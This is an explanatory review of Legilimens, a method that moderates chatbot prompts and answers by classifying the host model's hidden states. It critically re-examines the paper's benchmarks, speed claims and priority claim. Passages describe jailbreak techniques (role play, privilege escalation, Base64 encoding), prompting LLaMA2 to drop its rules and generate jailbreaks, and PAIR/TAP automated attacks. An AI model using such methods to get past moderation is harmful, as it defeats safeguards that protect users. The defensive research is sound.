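# Legilimens: content moderation for LLM services using the host model's own features

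## How Legilimens judges prompts and answers from the chat model's hidden states

Legilimens is a content moderation method for chat services, such as ChatGPT, that run on large language models (LLMs). It detects unsafe text, such as threats, hate speech or instructions for a crime, in users' prompts and the model's answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University described the method in *Legilimens*, presented at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2024. A very small classifier takes as input the numbers that the chat model computes on its way to an answer, and labels the prompt or the answer safe or unsafe.

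### The trouble with small filters and large ones

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but this training often fails, so providers also put filters around the models. Users write prompts called jailbreaks to get past the training or the filters. Wu and colleagues saw a dilemma in how to build the filters.

A small filter takes little compute to run but is easy to fool. For example, someone can write a harmful request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A capable chat model can decode the string and act on it, but a small classifier has not learned to decode it. Wu and colleagues adopt an argument from earlier jailbreak research that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it guards, because attackers will otherwise use the abilities that the filter lacks.

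A large filter costs a second model run. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes one that its developers made by fine-tuning Llama 2, itself a full-size language model. External classifiers of this kind, also called guard models, process the text separately from the chat model. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, put the overhead of a separate detector at up to 2x. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the waiting time of a service with filters on both sides as a sum:

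L = T(prompt filter) + T(chat model) + T(answer filter) + 2 T(network)

The times add together because the answer filter cannot start until the chat model has finished, and the user gets nothing until the filter has finished.

Legilimens uses the chat model itself for moderation, since it already processes every prompt and answer. Wu and colleagues call this the host model. They define a moderator M as a function from text to a verdict and write it as M = C ∘ H. H is part of the host model, has billions of parameters and runs anyway to serve the user. C is a small classifier applied to H's output, and only C needs training. The whole moderator is as large as a guard model, but the only extra computation is for C.

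### Two points in the exchange

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks, and each block outputs a new vector for every token, called a hidden state. LLaMA2-7B, one of five host models on which Wu and colleagues tried Legilimens, has 32 blocks, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. Inside each block, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so a hidden state late in a text can carry traces of everything before it.

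The model writes its answer one token at a time. From the last block's hidden state at the current end of the text it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats, until it picks a special token that ends the answer. Write p for the prompt, r for the answer, ⊕ for joining two texts, and H for a pass through the host. Then

first answer token = H(p)

end token = H(p ⊕ r)

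Legilimens takes hidden states only when the host computes the first answer token and the end token. The host's attention spans the whole prompt at the first point, and both the prompt and the complete answer at the second.

Legilimens uses the hidden state behind the first answer token for input moderation, which judges the prompt. It uses the state behind the end token for output moderation, which judges the answer, and for combined moderation, the strictest option, which flags an exchange if either the prompt or the answer is unsafe. The choice among them depends partly on the provider's policy. Input moderation can save computation by stopping an exchange before the host model generates an answer, but it also blocks prompts that the host would have handled safely. Output moderation lets those safe answers through, but the host has to generate them first.

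Wu and colleagues call the extracted vectors conceptual features, based on the intuition that a model builds up concepts of its input from block to block. They concatenate the vectors from the last m blocks. If each vector has d numbers, the classifier receives m × d numbers, however long the text is. The value of d is 4,096 in four of the five host models and 4,544 in Falcon-7B. By default, m = 1, so the classifier uses only the last block's vector.

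If a user sends a ten-token prompt asking how to rob a bank, and the host's states have 4,096 numbers each, every block produces ten vectors. Legilimens keeps only the tenth vector of the last block, from which the host is about to compute the first word of its reply. The simplest classifier has one layer, which multiplies these 4,096 numbers by two sets of weights to get a score for "safe" and a score for "unsafe". With 4,096 × 2 weights and 2 offsets, it has 8,194 parameters, which matches the lower end of the range that Wu and colleagues give, 8,000 to 4.7 million. Even the upper end is less than 0.1% of the size of a 7-billion-parameter host. A thousand-token prompt would give the host more work, but the classifier would still receive 4,096 numbers. Wu and colleagues describe the added work as O(1), meaning that it does not grow with the length of the text.

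If the verdict is "unsafe", the service can stop there. Otherwise the host model generates its answer. When it reaches the end token, it produces another vector of the same size, which goes to a classifier trained for output or combined moderation.

Attention gives the final state access to the earlier text, but the state may not keep what a moderator needs to know, because the host's training shapes that vector for choosing the next token. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether one vector is a good enough summary. Wu and colleagues also present the scheme as suitable for encoder-decoder models, which process their input in a separate stack of blocks, but all five of their hosts are decoder-only models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

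### Training the classifier

Training does not change the host model. Wu and colleagues run labelled text through it, collect the vector at the right point, and adjust the classifier until its output fits the labels. Researchers generally call this kind of classifier a probe. By default, Wu and colleagues use a three-layer MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small neural network of fully connected layers. They train it for 50 passes over the data, in batches of 256, on a single NVIDIA 3090 graphics card.

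Legilimens trains input moderation on prompts with safety labels, and output moderation on pairs of a prompt and an answer, with a label for the answer. Wu and colleagues take recorded pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers across 14 categories of harm, and have the host process each pair as if the exchange had just ended. In service, the host would write the answers itself. This difference may be small, because a host with fixed weights computes the same hidden state for a given text whoever wrote it. But the host's own answers will differ in style and content from those in the dataset, and the benchmark figures for output moderation also come from recorded answers.

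Finally, Wu and colleagues augment the training data by having another model, LLaMA2, rewrite 20% of the unsafe prompts as jailbreaks. A jailbreak changes the wording and framing of a request, which shifts the hidden states, possibly far enough that a classifier trained only on plain requests would miss it. The team instructs LLaMA2 to set its own rules aside and gives it a list of known types of disguise, such as role play, and a few examples. The rewritten prompts keep their "unsafe" label. This step made a large difference in the team's attack tests.

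### More blocks, deeper classifiers

Wu and colleagues varied the number of blocks m and the depth of the classifier, and reported four measures. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it misses. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the classifier's scores rank unsafe items above safe ones, regardless of the cut-off for flagging; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

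For combined moderation, raising m from 1 to 9 changed accuracy by at most 0.37 percentage points on any host, and Wu and colleagues conclude that m has little impact. That test could hardly have shown much else. Its unsafe examples all come from BeaverTails and its safe ones all contain prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of ordinary instructions, and even a one-layer classifier tells the two apart with 97.5% to 99.5% accuracy. Output moderation is harder. Every prompt in BeaverTails is unsafe, so the classifier has to separate harmful from harmless answers to the same sort of question. These are the accuracies in percent that Wu and colleagues report for that task:

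| Host | m = 1, three layers (default) | m = 9, three layers | m = 1, one layer | m = 1, nine layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| LLaMA2 | 87.3 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Falcon | 86.1 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Dolly | 81.5 | 64.9 | 76.3 | 51.1 |
| Vicuna | 85.4 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 81.1 |

On four hosts, the extra blocks improve accuracy by about a point at most. On Dolly, accuracy holds at m = 3 but falls to 79.4% at m = 5 and 64.9% at m = 9. That last figure doesn't fit the other results for the same setting. Wu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 15.7% and a false negative rate of 16.6%, which imply an accuracy of about 84%, and the AUC falls only from 0.897 to 0.869. Perhaps the features still separated the answers well but the team computed accuracy with a badly placed cut-off, or perhaps the figures come from different training runs. Either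 way, these results give a provider little reason to go beyond m = 1.

The classifier's depth matters more. Going from one layer to three adds between 1.9 points (LLaMA2) and 5.7 points (ChatGLM3), so a weighted sum of the last block's values misses some of the information they hold about an answer's safety. The gains stop beyond three layers, and the nine-layer classifier on Dolly does little better than chance.

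Wu and colleagues chose the last block without testing a middle block on its own in either experiment, though published results gave them a reason to. In a 32-block host, m = 9 reaches back only to block 24, and it always includes the last block. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of OPT-6.7B, a 32-layer model, to tell true statements from false ones. Average accuracy was 71.0% with the 20th layer and 64.5% with the last. They had suspected the last layer would do worse because it is mainly used to produce the next token. Their result may not carry over to safety, which is a different property from truthfulness.

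### What a provider gives up

Legilimens requires access to the host model's hidden states, which a company has if it runs its own model or an open-weight one. A business that rents a closed model through an API receives only text, so it cannot use Legilimens unless the model's owner runs it.

Each host also needs its own classifier, because the numbers in a hidden state mean different things in different models. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built a similar filter in *HSF*, say that it does not generalise across models. Wu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every host and report no attempt to move one between hosts, although Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA2 and the pair would have made a natural experiment. This matters because providers update their models often, and an update may shift the hidden states enough to require retraining. Retraining at least needs little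 labelled data. With 1,000 labelled examples, combined moderation reached 93.9% to 96.4% accuracy depending on the host, though that is the easy test.

Legilimens cannot screen a prompt before it reaches the host. Chen (2026) argues in *COGNIT-Guard* that no detector that uses a host's hidden states can serve as a gateway in front of a mix of models, or in front of a model hosted elsewhere. The objection is sound, though Chen was proposing a stand-alone filter and had an interest in the comparison. The amount of wasted computation depends on how many prompts are blocked, since each blocked prompt still takes one pass through the host. Nothing is wasted on a prompt that the host goes on to answer, because the host had to process it anyway.

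Waiting for the end token is more awkward because most chat services stream answers word by word, and Legilimens gives no verdict until the answer is complete. The provider can hold the answer back until then, which makes users wait, or stream it and try to withdraw the text afterwards. Hu and colleagues describe existing services that withdraw text after showing it, and note that this is arguably too late because the user may already have seen it. They restricted their own detector to prompts partly for this reason.

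### The claim to be first

Wu and colleagues write that they show "for the first time" that features from chat models allow effective and efficient moderation. They acknowledge two earlier uses of hidden states, both for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One is Azaria and Mitchell's work, first posted in April 2023. Their method is nearly the same as that of Legilimens. It leaves the model unchanged and feeds a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to a small fully connected network, which assigns one of two labels. Azaria and Mitchell also proposed running the classifier alongside the model's output, because it needs little computation.

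The other is *INSIDE* (2024), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, which is less closely related. It uses the last token's state from a middle layer to summarize a whole answer, much as Legilimens uses the last block's state at the end token. It has the model answer the same question ten times and measures how much the ten summaries differ, on the theory that the answers will agree if the model has learned the correct one. It trains no classifier, but generating ten answers per question takes far more compute than Legilimens, which is meant to add almost none.

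MULI, a detector that Hu and colleagues published in May 2024, is the strongest challenge to the claim, but Wu and colleagues do not cite it. It flags toxic prompts using the scores that a chat model gives to every possible first token of its answer. Words such as "Sorry" score higher after a toxic prompt, even when the model goes on to comply. MULI feeds all these scores to a sparse logistic regression, a weighted sum in which most weights are zero, and adds almost no computation to running the model. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.3% for Llama Guard. The first-token scores are a linear function of the last hidden state, as Qian and colleagues note of language models in general. MULI and the input moderation of Legilimens therefore use nearly the same information at the same moment.

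Other researchers arrived at similar designs within weeks. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ToxicDetector, which compares the last prompt token's state in every layer with those of known toxic concepts and gives the results to an MLP. Qian and colleagues' filter, from September 2024, classifies the final layer's states for up to eight tokens at the end of the prompt.

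The broad claim does not hold, because MULI had already shown that a chat model's own computations can support accurate moderation of prompts with little compute. A narrower claim does hold. Among these methods, only Legilimens also checks whether a finished answer is safe, using the same kind of feature and the same small classifier as for the prompt. MULI, ToxicDetector and Qian and colleagues' filter check only prompts, and the hallucination detectors check whether answers are true.

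## The authors' benchmark tests of accuracy and speed against external classifiers

Wu and colleagues compared Legilimens, using LLaMA2-7B as the host model, against seven external classifiers available in 2024. OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API are web services that score text for harmful content. BeaverDam-7B, from Peking University, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2, from Meta, are guard models. GradSafe, which trains no classifier, compares the gradients that safe and unsafe prompts produce in a language model (the changes that training on those prompts would make to its weights). The team also prompted two general chat models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, to classify the content.

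Six of the test datasets contain no jailbreaks. Four of them test input moderation, though three of these four hold social media posts and online comments rather than prompts to a chatbot: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and Jigsaw. The fourth, OIG-Safety, has messages with the labels "casual" and "needs intervention". BeaverTails tests output moderation, and a mix of BeaverTails and Alpaca-GPT4 tests combined moderation. These are the accuracies in percent:

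| Classifier | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech | OIG-Safety | Jigsaw | BeaverTails | Combined set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.9 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| Perspective | 64.8 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 78.3 | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| BeaverDam-7B | 66.7 | 74.2 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.4 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 77.4 | 68.4 |
| GradSafe | 69.8 | 67.7 | 78.9 | 66.0 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
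| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.0 | 75.5 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 65.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.4 | 68.0 | 83.0 | 73.0 |
| Legilimens | 82.2 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 99.6 |

Legilimens leads on five of the six datasets, by 8 to 15 points on the four for input moderation and by 24 points on the combined set. It ranks second to BeaverDam on BeaverTails.

The classifiers also make different kinds of errors. In each cell below, the first number is the false negative rate and the second the false positive rate, in percent:

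| Classifier | Measuring Hate Speech | Jigsaw | BeaverTails | Combined set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.8 / 55.3 | 34.8 / 10.6 | 81.0 / 6.8 | 87.0 / 0.0 |
| Perspective | 4.0 / 36.8 | 41.3 / 0.5 | 90.7 / 6.4 | 92.7 / 0.0 |
| BeaverDam-7B | 8.4 / 35.7 | 56.3 / 6.5 | 8.1 / 4.8 | 47.5 / 0.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.6 / 27.0 | 91.9 / 2.6 | 36.1 / 6.1 | 60.6 / 0.2 |
| Legilimens | 10.5 / 8.4 | 16.6 / 8.8 | 11.4 / 12.0 | 0.5 / 0.2 |

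On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, OpenAI's service catches more hateful comments than Legilimens, but it also flags over half of the acceptable ones. Changing a baseline's cut-off would reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, and might raise its accuracy. Wu and colleagues give no AUC for the baselines in this comparison, so the gaps in accuracy reflect both the quality of each classifier's scores and the choice of cut-off.

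### Training on the test's own labels

Wu and colleagues trained a new classifier for each dataset on that dataset's own training examples, from 12,578 in HateXplain to 239,204 in Jigsaw. Legilimens could therefore learn where each group of annotators drew the line between safe and unsafe. Most of the baselines had no such preparation, and the exceptions did well. BeaverDam's makers had trained it on BeaverTails, and it had the best result on that dataset. The best baseline on Jigsaw was Perspective, which comes from the Google unit that released the dataset. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, list Perspective's scores, including insult, threat, identity attack and sexually explicit content, which are all Jigsaw labels too.

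Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2, on Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* page, gives the model's results on BeaverTails before and after extra training on that dataset. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags, rose from 0.736 to 0.852. The false positive rate also rose, from 5.9% to 10.1%. The error rates that Wu and colleagues report correspond to F1 scores of about 0.76 for the unmodified Llama Guard 2 and 0.89 for Legilimens. Meta used a smaller release of BeaverTails and its own split, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, training raised Llama Guard 2's F1 by about 0.12, close to the 0.13 gap between the unmodified model and Legilimens.

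The comparison does suggest that a provider with thousands of labelled examples of what it wants to block can expect a probe that needs little compute to do better on that policy than a service that wasn't trained on it. Only the comparison with BeaverDam on BeaverTails tests whether hidden states are a better basis for moderation than a guard model with the same training, and BeaverDam did better.

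### Rude comments and hazard categories

Llama Guard 2 has the lowest accuracy on Jigsaw because it missed 92% of the unsafe comments. Meta trained it on 11 hazard categories. Nine concern crimes, sexual exploitation of children, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, privacy, intellectual property and specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, and a tenth covers erotica. The remaining category, "hate", covers only text that demeans people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. The model card on Hugging Face also lists threats as a type of non-violent crime.

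Jigsaw's identity attack, threat and sexually explicit labels therefore have at least partial counterparts in Meta's policy, but its insult and obscenity labels have none. A comment that calls a politician an idiot counts as unsafe in Jigsaw, but Llama Guard 2 is right to pass it under its own rules. Some of the misses may still be real failures, but Wu and colleagues do not break them down by label. Operators can also replace the categories in Llama Guard 2's prompt, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, but the team does not report trying this.

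The GPT models had a similar disadvantage. For input and combined moderation, the team asked them whether the text was related to sexuality, hate, violence, self-harm or harassment. None of these covers financial crime, such as forging a cheque, which is a category in BeaverTails. OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective have no category for it either. Wu and colleagues write that both services perform roughly like random guessing on BeaverTails, and suggest that they cannot judge answers when the prompts are already unsafe. But random guessing would flag harmless answers as often as harmful ones, and these services flag few of either, probably in part because their categories are narrow.

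Llama Guard 2 also names the categories that a text violates. To give Legilimens a similar ability, the team trained five classifiers on Jigsaw, one for each label. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% for obscenity to 93.2% for identity attacks. The classifier for sexually explicit comments missed 29.7% of them, perhaps because the original data had almost eight negative examples for every positive one.

The team seems to have tested GPT-4 on only 100 HateXplain posts, since its error rates there correspond exactly to 5 misses among 56 unsafe posts and 21 false alarms among 44 safe ones. With so few posts, GPT-4's accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is larger than Legilimens's 8.2-point lead. Some of the other published figures are inconsistent. On BeaverTails, GPT-4's error rates of 67.3% and 17.6% make its reported accuracy of 83% impossible, whatever the mix of safe and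 unsafe answers. BeaverDam's error rates on the same dataset imply an accuracy of about 93% instead of the reported 89.5%, which would put it some 5 points ahead of Legilimens. Legilimens's own accuracy on OIG-Safety is about two points higher than its error rates imply for a test set that is half unsafe. These problems don't change the ranking on input moderation, but small gaps in the table deserve little weight.

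### BeaverTails and the combined set

Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails from questions, averaging 14 words, that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, wrote several answers to each question, and crowdworkers judged each question-answer pair against the 14 categories of harm. In the larger of the two releases, 55% of the pairs are unsafe, and annotators agree on the safety label 81.68% of the time. Wu and colleagues settled disagreements by a vote, which removes some of the noise in the labels. People probably also disagree about some of the 12% of answers that Legilimens misclassifies.

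The larger release has 99,734 distinct pairs for 16,851 questions, or about six answers per question. Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of their pairs and tested it on the rest, but do not say whether they kept all the answers to a question in the same set. If they did not, most of the test questions also appeared in the training set, and the classifier's accuracy on answers to new questions may be lower than 88.1%.

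For the combined set, the team added an equal number of samples from Alpaca-GPT4. All the BeaverTails exchanges are labelled unsafe and all the Alpaca-GPT4 ones safe. A classifier can reach 99.6% by recognising harmful questions, but it could also use the style or length of the answers, since Alpaca-7B wrote the BeaverTails answers and GPT-4 wrote the others. Length is a plausible cue because *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites a finding by Kale and Vishwanath that probes on hidden states are sensitive to shifts in text length.

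The answer also has no effect on the label. A BeaverTails question with a harmless answer counts as unsafe, and the set contains no safe question with a harmful answer. This penalised baselines that judge answers. BeaverDam missed 47.5% of the unsafe exchanges, against 0.5% for Legilimens. But about 45% of the BeaverTails pairs are safe by the dataset's own labels. In the test of output moderation, BeaverDam had correctly passed 95% of those and missed 8% of the unsafe pairs. If it gave the same verdicts again, the share of BeaverTails exchanges that it passed would be

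0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.08 ≈ 0.47

This is almost exactly BeaverDam's miss rate on the combined set. BeaverDam probably judged answers the same way in both tests, but the harmless answers it correctly passed in the first counted as misses in the second. The same calculation gives 62% for Llama Guard 2, close to its reported 60.6%. Legilimens had learned the new rule from the training data.

Wu and colleagues also used the combined task to test how few labelled examples Legilimens needs. With 100 examples, about 0.1% of the full training set, it reached 97.3% accuracy on LLaMA2. Accuracy on the other hosts ranged from 86.5% (Dolly) to 94.8% (ChatGLM3). The team takes this as evidence that Legilimens takes few resources to set up. That may be true, but the combined task is easy, and the team did not repeat the experiment on BeaverTails alone, so a provider that wants output moderation has no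 estimate of how many labels it would need.

### Prompts from unseen datasets

In another experiment, the team trained Legilimens for input moderation on BeaverTails questions and an equal number of safe prompts from PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks. It then tried the classifiers on six sets of harmful prompts that they had not seen in training. The table gives the accuracies in percent, with the result on held-out prompts from the training sources in the first row:

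| Test set | Prompts | ChatGLM3 | LLaMA2 | Falcon | Dolly | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails and PIQA | 6,546 | 97.53 | 98.58 | 97.82 | 96.12 | 98.03 |
| HarmBench | 320 | 90.94 | 79.69 | 59.38 | 82.19 | 73.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 99.00 | 100.00 | 95.00 | 96.00 | 99.00 |
| MaliciousInstructions | 100 | 99.00 | 100.00 | 87.00 | 97.00 | 99.00 |
| JADE | 80 | 90.00 | 88.75 | 83.75 | 91.25 | 83.75 |
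| HExPHI | 330 | 98.79 | 96.06 | 80.91 | 91.21 | 91.52 |
| TDCRedTeaming | 50 | 96.00 | 86.00 | 62.00 | 88.00 | 84.00 |

Similar accuracy on the training sources does not guarantee similar accuracy on other datasets. On held-out prompts from those sources, Legilimens does slightly better with Falcon as the host model than with ChatGLM3, but on HarmBench it detects 59% of the harmful prompts with Falcon and 91% with ChatGLM3. HarmBench includes cybercrime and copyright violations, which are not among the 14 categories of BeaverTails, and this may explain some of the misses. HExPHI is closer to the training data, because its makers drew partly on the same collection of provocative questions that Ji and colleagues used for BeaverTails.

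Every prompt in the six unseen sets is harmful, so accuracy here is the share of prompts that the classifier catches, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. The experiment therefore does not test whether Legilimens wrongly flags unfamiliar safe prompts, particularly those that look dangerous. The model card on Hugging Face gives the example of a user asking how to kill a process in Linux. Meta tested Llama Guard 2 for false refusals on the XSTest dataset and found a false positive rate of 8.4%. Wu and colleagues report no comparable test. They also did not run the baselines on the six unseen sets, where Legilimens would not have had the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test.

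### Speed and cost

The team measured speed as the average extra time needed to moderate each comment in the Jigsaw test set. Legilimens took 0.003 milliseconds and BeaverDam, the fastest baseline, took 30.121, which is the basis for the claimed speedup of "over 10,040×". The average was 90 milliseconds for Perspective, 395 for GradSafe, 431 for Llama Guard 2, 567 for OpenAI's Moderation API, 682 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 802 for GPT-4.

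The figure for Legilimens excludes the host model's own running time. That is reasonable for measuring added work, since the host has to run anyway, but a user waits for both the host and the moderation. Khatri and colleagues observed typical generation times of 50 to 500 milliseconds with a similar probe. If BeaverDam's 30 milliseconds were added to that, the user would wait 6% to 60% longer. Avoiding this delay is a real saving, but a much smaller one than you would expect from the factor of 10,000.

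The average is also a poor guide to how long a single live query takes. At 0.003 milliseconds each, all 59,801 comments in the Jigsaw test set would take less than 0.2 seconds, so the team probably classified many vectors at once. Khatri and colleagues report under 1 millisecond for their own probe, which has 12.6 million parameters. That figure is safer for planning, and it is still negligible compared with the time it takes to generate an answer.

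The baselines' times are not all comparable either. Four of the seven are web services, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted network time. Llama Guard 2 took 14 times as long as BeaverDam, though it is only slightly larger. It writes its verdict as text, one token at a time, and the sample code in its Hugging Face model card allows up to 100 tokens. Meta notes there that the first token's probability is enough for a score, so a faster set-up was possible, but the team does not say which set-up it used.

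A rough count of operations avoids these problems. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token that it reads. For a text of 500 tokens, a guard model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs

2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 trillion operations

The largest Legilimens classifier, with 4.7 million parameters, processes a single vector:

2 × 4.7 million ≈ 9 million operations

The guard model does about 850,000 times as much computation as Legilimens's classifier. It also does slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter host needs to read the same text, so adding it more than doubles the computation for reading. This difference is the strongest argument for Legilimens's design, and it doesn't depend on how anyone timed the baselines. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) makes a similar case for classifiers that reuse a serving model's hidden states, because a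 single model call then handles generation and classification.

Wu and colleagues also varied the length of the input and fitted a straight line to the time each of four methods took. The slopes were 0.02 for OpenAI's Moderation API, 0.003 for Perspective, 0.0004 for BeaverDam and practically zero for Legilimens, as its design implies. They say in the abstract that they provide a framework for analysing cost-effectiveness theoretically, but the paper contains only these slopes and the argument that the added work is O(1) for Legilimens and O(n) for the others, where n is the length of the text. They do not weigh the amount of computation against the consequences of missed harms or false alarms.

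## Tests against jailbreak attempts

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker with the same access as any customer, who can write any prompt, read the reply and revise the prompt, but cannot see the host model's weights, its hidden states or the classifier. They exclude white-box attacks, which use a model's internals to compute a prompt, because they consider them inapplicable to this setting.

The assumption is reasonable for a company that keeps its model secret. It is weaker for the five host models in the experiments, because anyone can download and study them, though not the trained classifier. Wang, Ji and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025), a survey and evaluation of jailbreak defences, that prompts computed on one model can also work on another. A service with secret weights may therefore still receive such prompts, and Wu and colleagues report no test with them.

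### Fixed templates

The team collected jailbreak templates from the internet and inserted the BeaverTails questions into them. Some templates set up a role play ("pretending"), some turn the request into a different task ("attention shifting"), and some tell the model that its restrictions no longer apply ("privilege escalation"). Others encode the text or splice it together from pieces ("syntactic transformation"). The table gives accuracy in percent on the resulting datasets, with the change from the plain version in brackets:

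| Classifier | BeaverTails answers, jailbreak prompts | Combined set, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 48.0 (−3.8) | 53.4 (−0.5) |
| Perspective | 46.0 (−1.8) | 48.5 (−3.3) |
| BeaverDam-7B | 73.8 (−15.8) | 61.8 (−13.2) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.7 (−1.7) | 66.2 (−2.3) |
| GradSafe | 57.1 (−16.7) | 76.9 (+1.4) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.0 (−9.7) | 44.4 (−11.4) |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 (−8.0) | 60.3 (−12.7) |
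| Legilimens | 84.5 (−3.6) | 97.3 (−2.2) |

Legilimens leads in both columns, but BeaverDam's published accuracy of 73.8% is probably a mistake. BeaverDam's published error rates on the BeaverTails answers correspond exactly to 290 misses among 1,074 unsafe answers and 27 false alarms among 926 safe ones. The same split between unsafe and safe answers reproduces the published accuracies of Llama Guard 2, GradSafe and Perspective. Those 317 errors in 2,000 answers give BeaverDam an accuracy of 84.2%, level with Legilimens. BeaverDam's accuracy still drops more than Legilimens's with the jailbreak templates, by about 9 points from the 93% that its error rates imply for plain prompts.

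With jailbreak prompts, Legilimens misses fewer harmful answers than BeaverDam (14.8% against 27.0%) but wrongly flags more harmless ones (16.4% against 2.9%).

The 97.3% on the combined set is less informative than the 84.5%. The team put the harmful prompts into templates but left the safe prompts from Alpaca-GPT4 as they were, so a classifier could do well by recognising a template. In the test of output moderation, both harmful and harmless answers follow templated prompts, so recognising the template doesn't help. That test is still somewhat artificial, because Wu and colleagues describe changing only the prompts. The answers are presumably the ones that Alpaca-7B wrote to the plain questions, whereas a model jailbroken by a role-play prompt might answer in character.

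### Encoded text and the effect of augmentation

Across the five hosts, accuracy on the combined jailbreak set ranges from 93.9% (Vicuna) to 98.8% (Falcon). The next table breaks down the share of unsafe exchanges that Legilimens missed, in percent. The first number in each cell is with data augmentation, the rewriting of some unsafe training prompts as jailbreaks, and the second is without it:

| Template | ChatGLM3 | LLaMA2 | Falcon | Dolly | Vicuna |
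|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 0.1 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 2.7 / 8.5 | 0.3 / 1.4 |
| Attention shifting | 0.1 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 12.1 | 1.9 / 13.3 | 16.9 / 18.7 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 2.3 | 3.7 / 21.7 | 10.0 / 13.5 |
| Syntactic transformation | 15.3 / 18.3 | 13.3 / 37.8 | 5.0 / 8.8 | 29.1 / 36.4 | 22.4 / 39.4 |

Legilimens is weakest against encoded or spliced text on every host. Wu and colleagues suggest that the hosts may fail to understand such text. If so, some of the misses would do little harm, since a host that cannot decode a request cannot fulfil it. But the case for using the host's own features depends partly on the host being able to understand whatever an attacker writes for it, and models of 6 to 7 billion parameters are a weak test of that.

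The team also writes that the other three kinds of template have little impact. That is true for four of the hosts, but on Vicuna, Legilimens misses 16.9% of the unsafe exchanges that use attention shifting and 10.0% of those that use privilege escalation.

Augmentation raises overall accuracy by 1.4 points (ChatGLM3) to 8.4 points (Dolly), with little change in false alarms. But it rewrites only unsafe prompts, so the classifier may partly learn to treat a disguise itself as a sign of danger. This test would not show that, because none of its safe prompts are disguised.

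It is also unclear whether the classifier was trained on these templates. Wu and colleagues write that they trained Legilimens on the training portion of each dataset, and list 86,162 training examples for the combined jailbreak set. Yet they state that all the templates were new to the classifier. The same LLaMA2 result, 97.34%, appears under both descriptions. The training and test templates may have differed, or one description may be wrong. The large effect of augmentation on encoded text fits better with the templates being new, because a classifier trained on thousands of such examples should not have missed 37.8% of them on LLaMA2.

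### Attackers that revise their prompts

PAIR and TAP are automated attacks in which one language model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again. TAP explores several lines of attack at once. Wu and colleagues used Vicuna-7B as the attacking model and allowed up to 60 attempts per goal for PAIR and 70 for TAP. An attack succeeded if any attempt produced an answer that fulfilled the harmful goal. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts. These are the attack success rates in percent against Vicuna, as judged by GPT-4:

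| Attack and source of goals | Goals | No Legilimens | Legilimens without augmentation | Legilimens with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, BeaverTails | 30 | 93.3 | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| PAIR, AdvBench | 50 | 100 | 68 | 12 |
| TAP, BeaverTails | 30 | 93.3 | 40 | 3.3 |
| TAP, AdvBench | 50 | 96 | 66 | 16 |

The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0% to 17% for one success in 30, 5% to 24% for 6 in 50, and 7% to 29% for 8 in 50. Augmentation still clearly helps, since PAIR's 68% success rate on AdvBench without it has an interval of about 53% to 80%. The human check lowered some of the rates, most of all PAIR's success on the unprotected model with the BeaverTails goals, which fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. After the check, the success rates against Legilimens with augmentation were 3.3% on those goals and 10% (PAIR) and 16% (TAP) on AdvBench.

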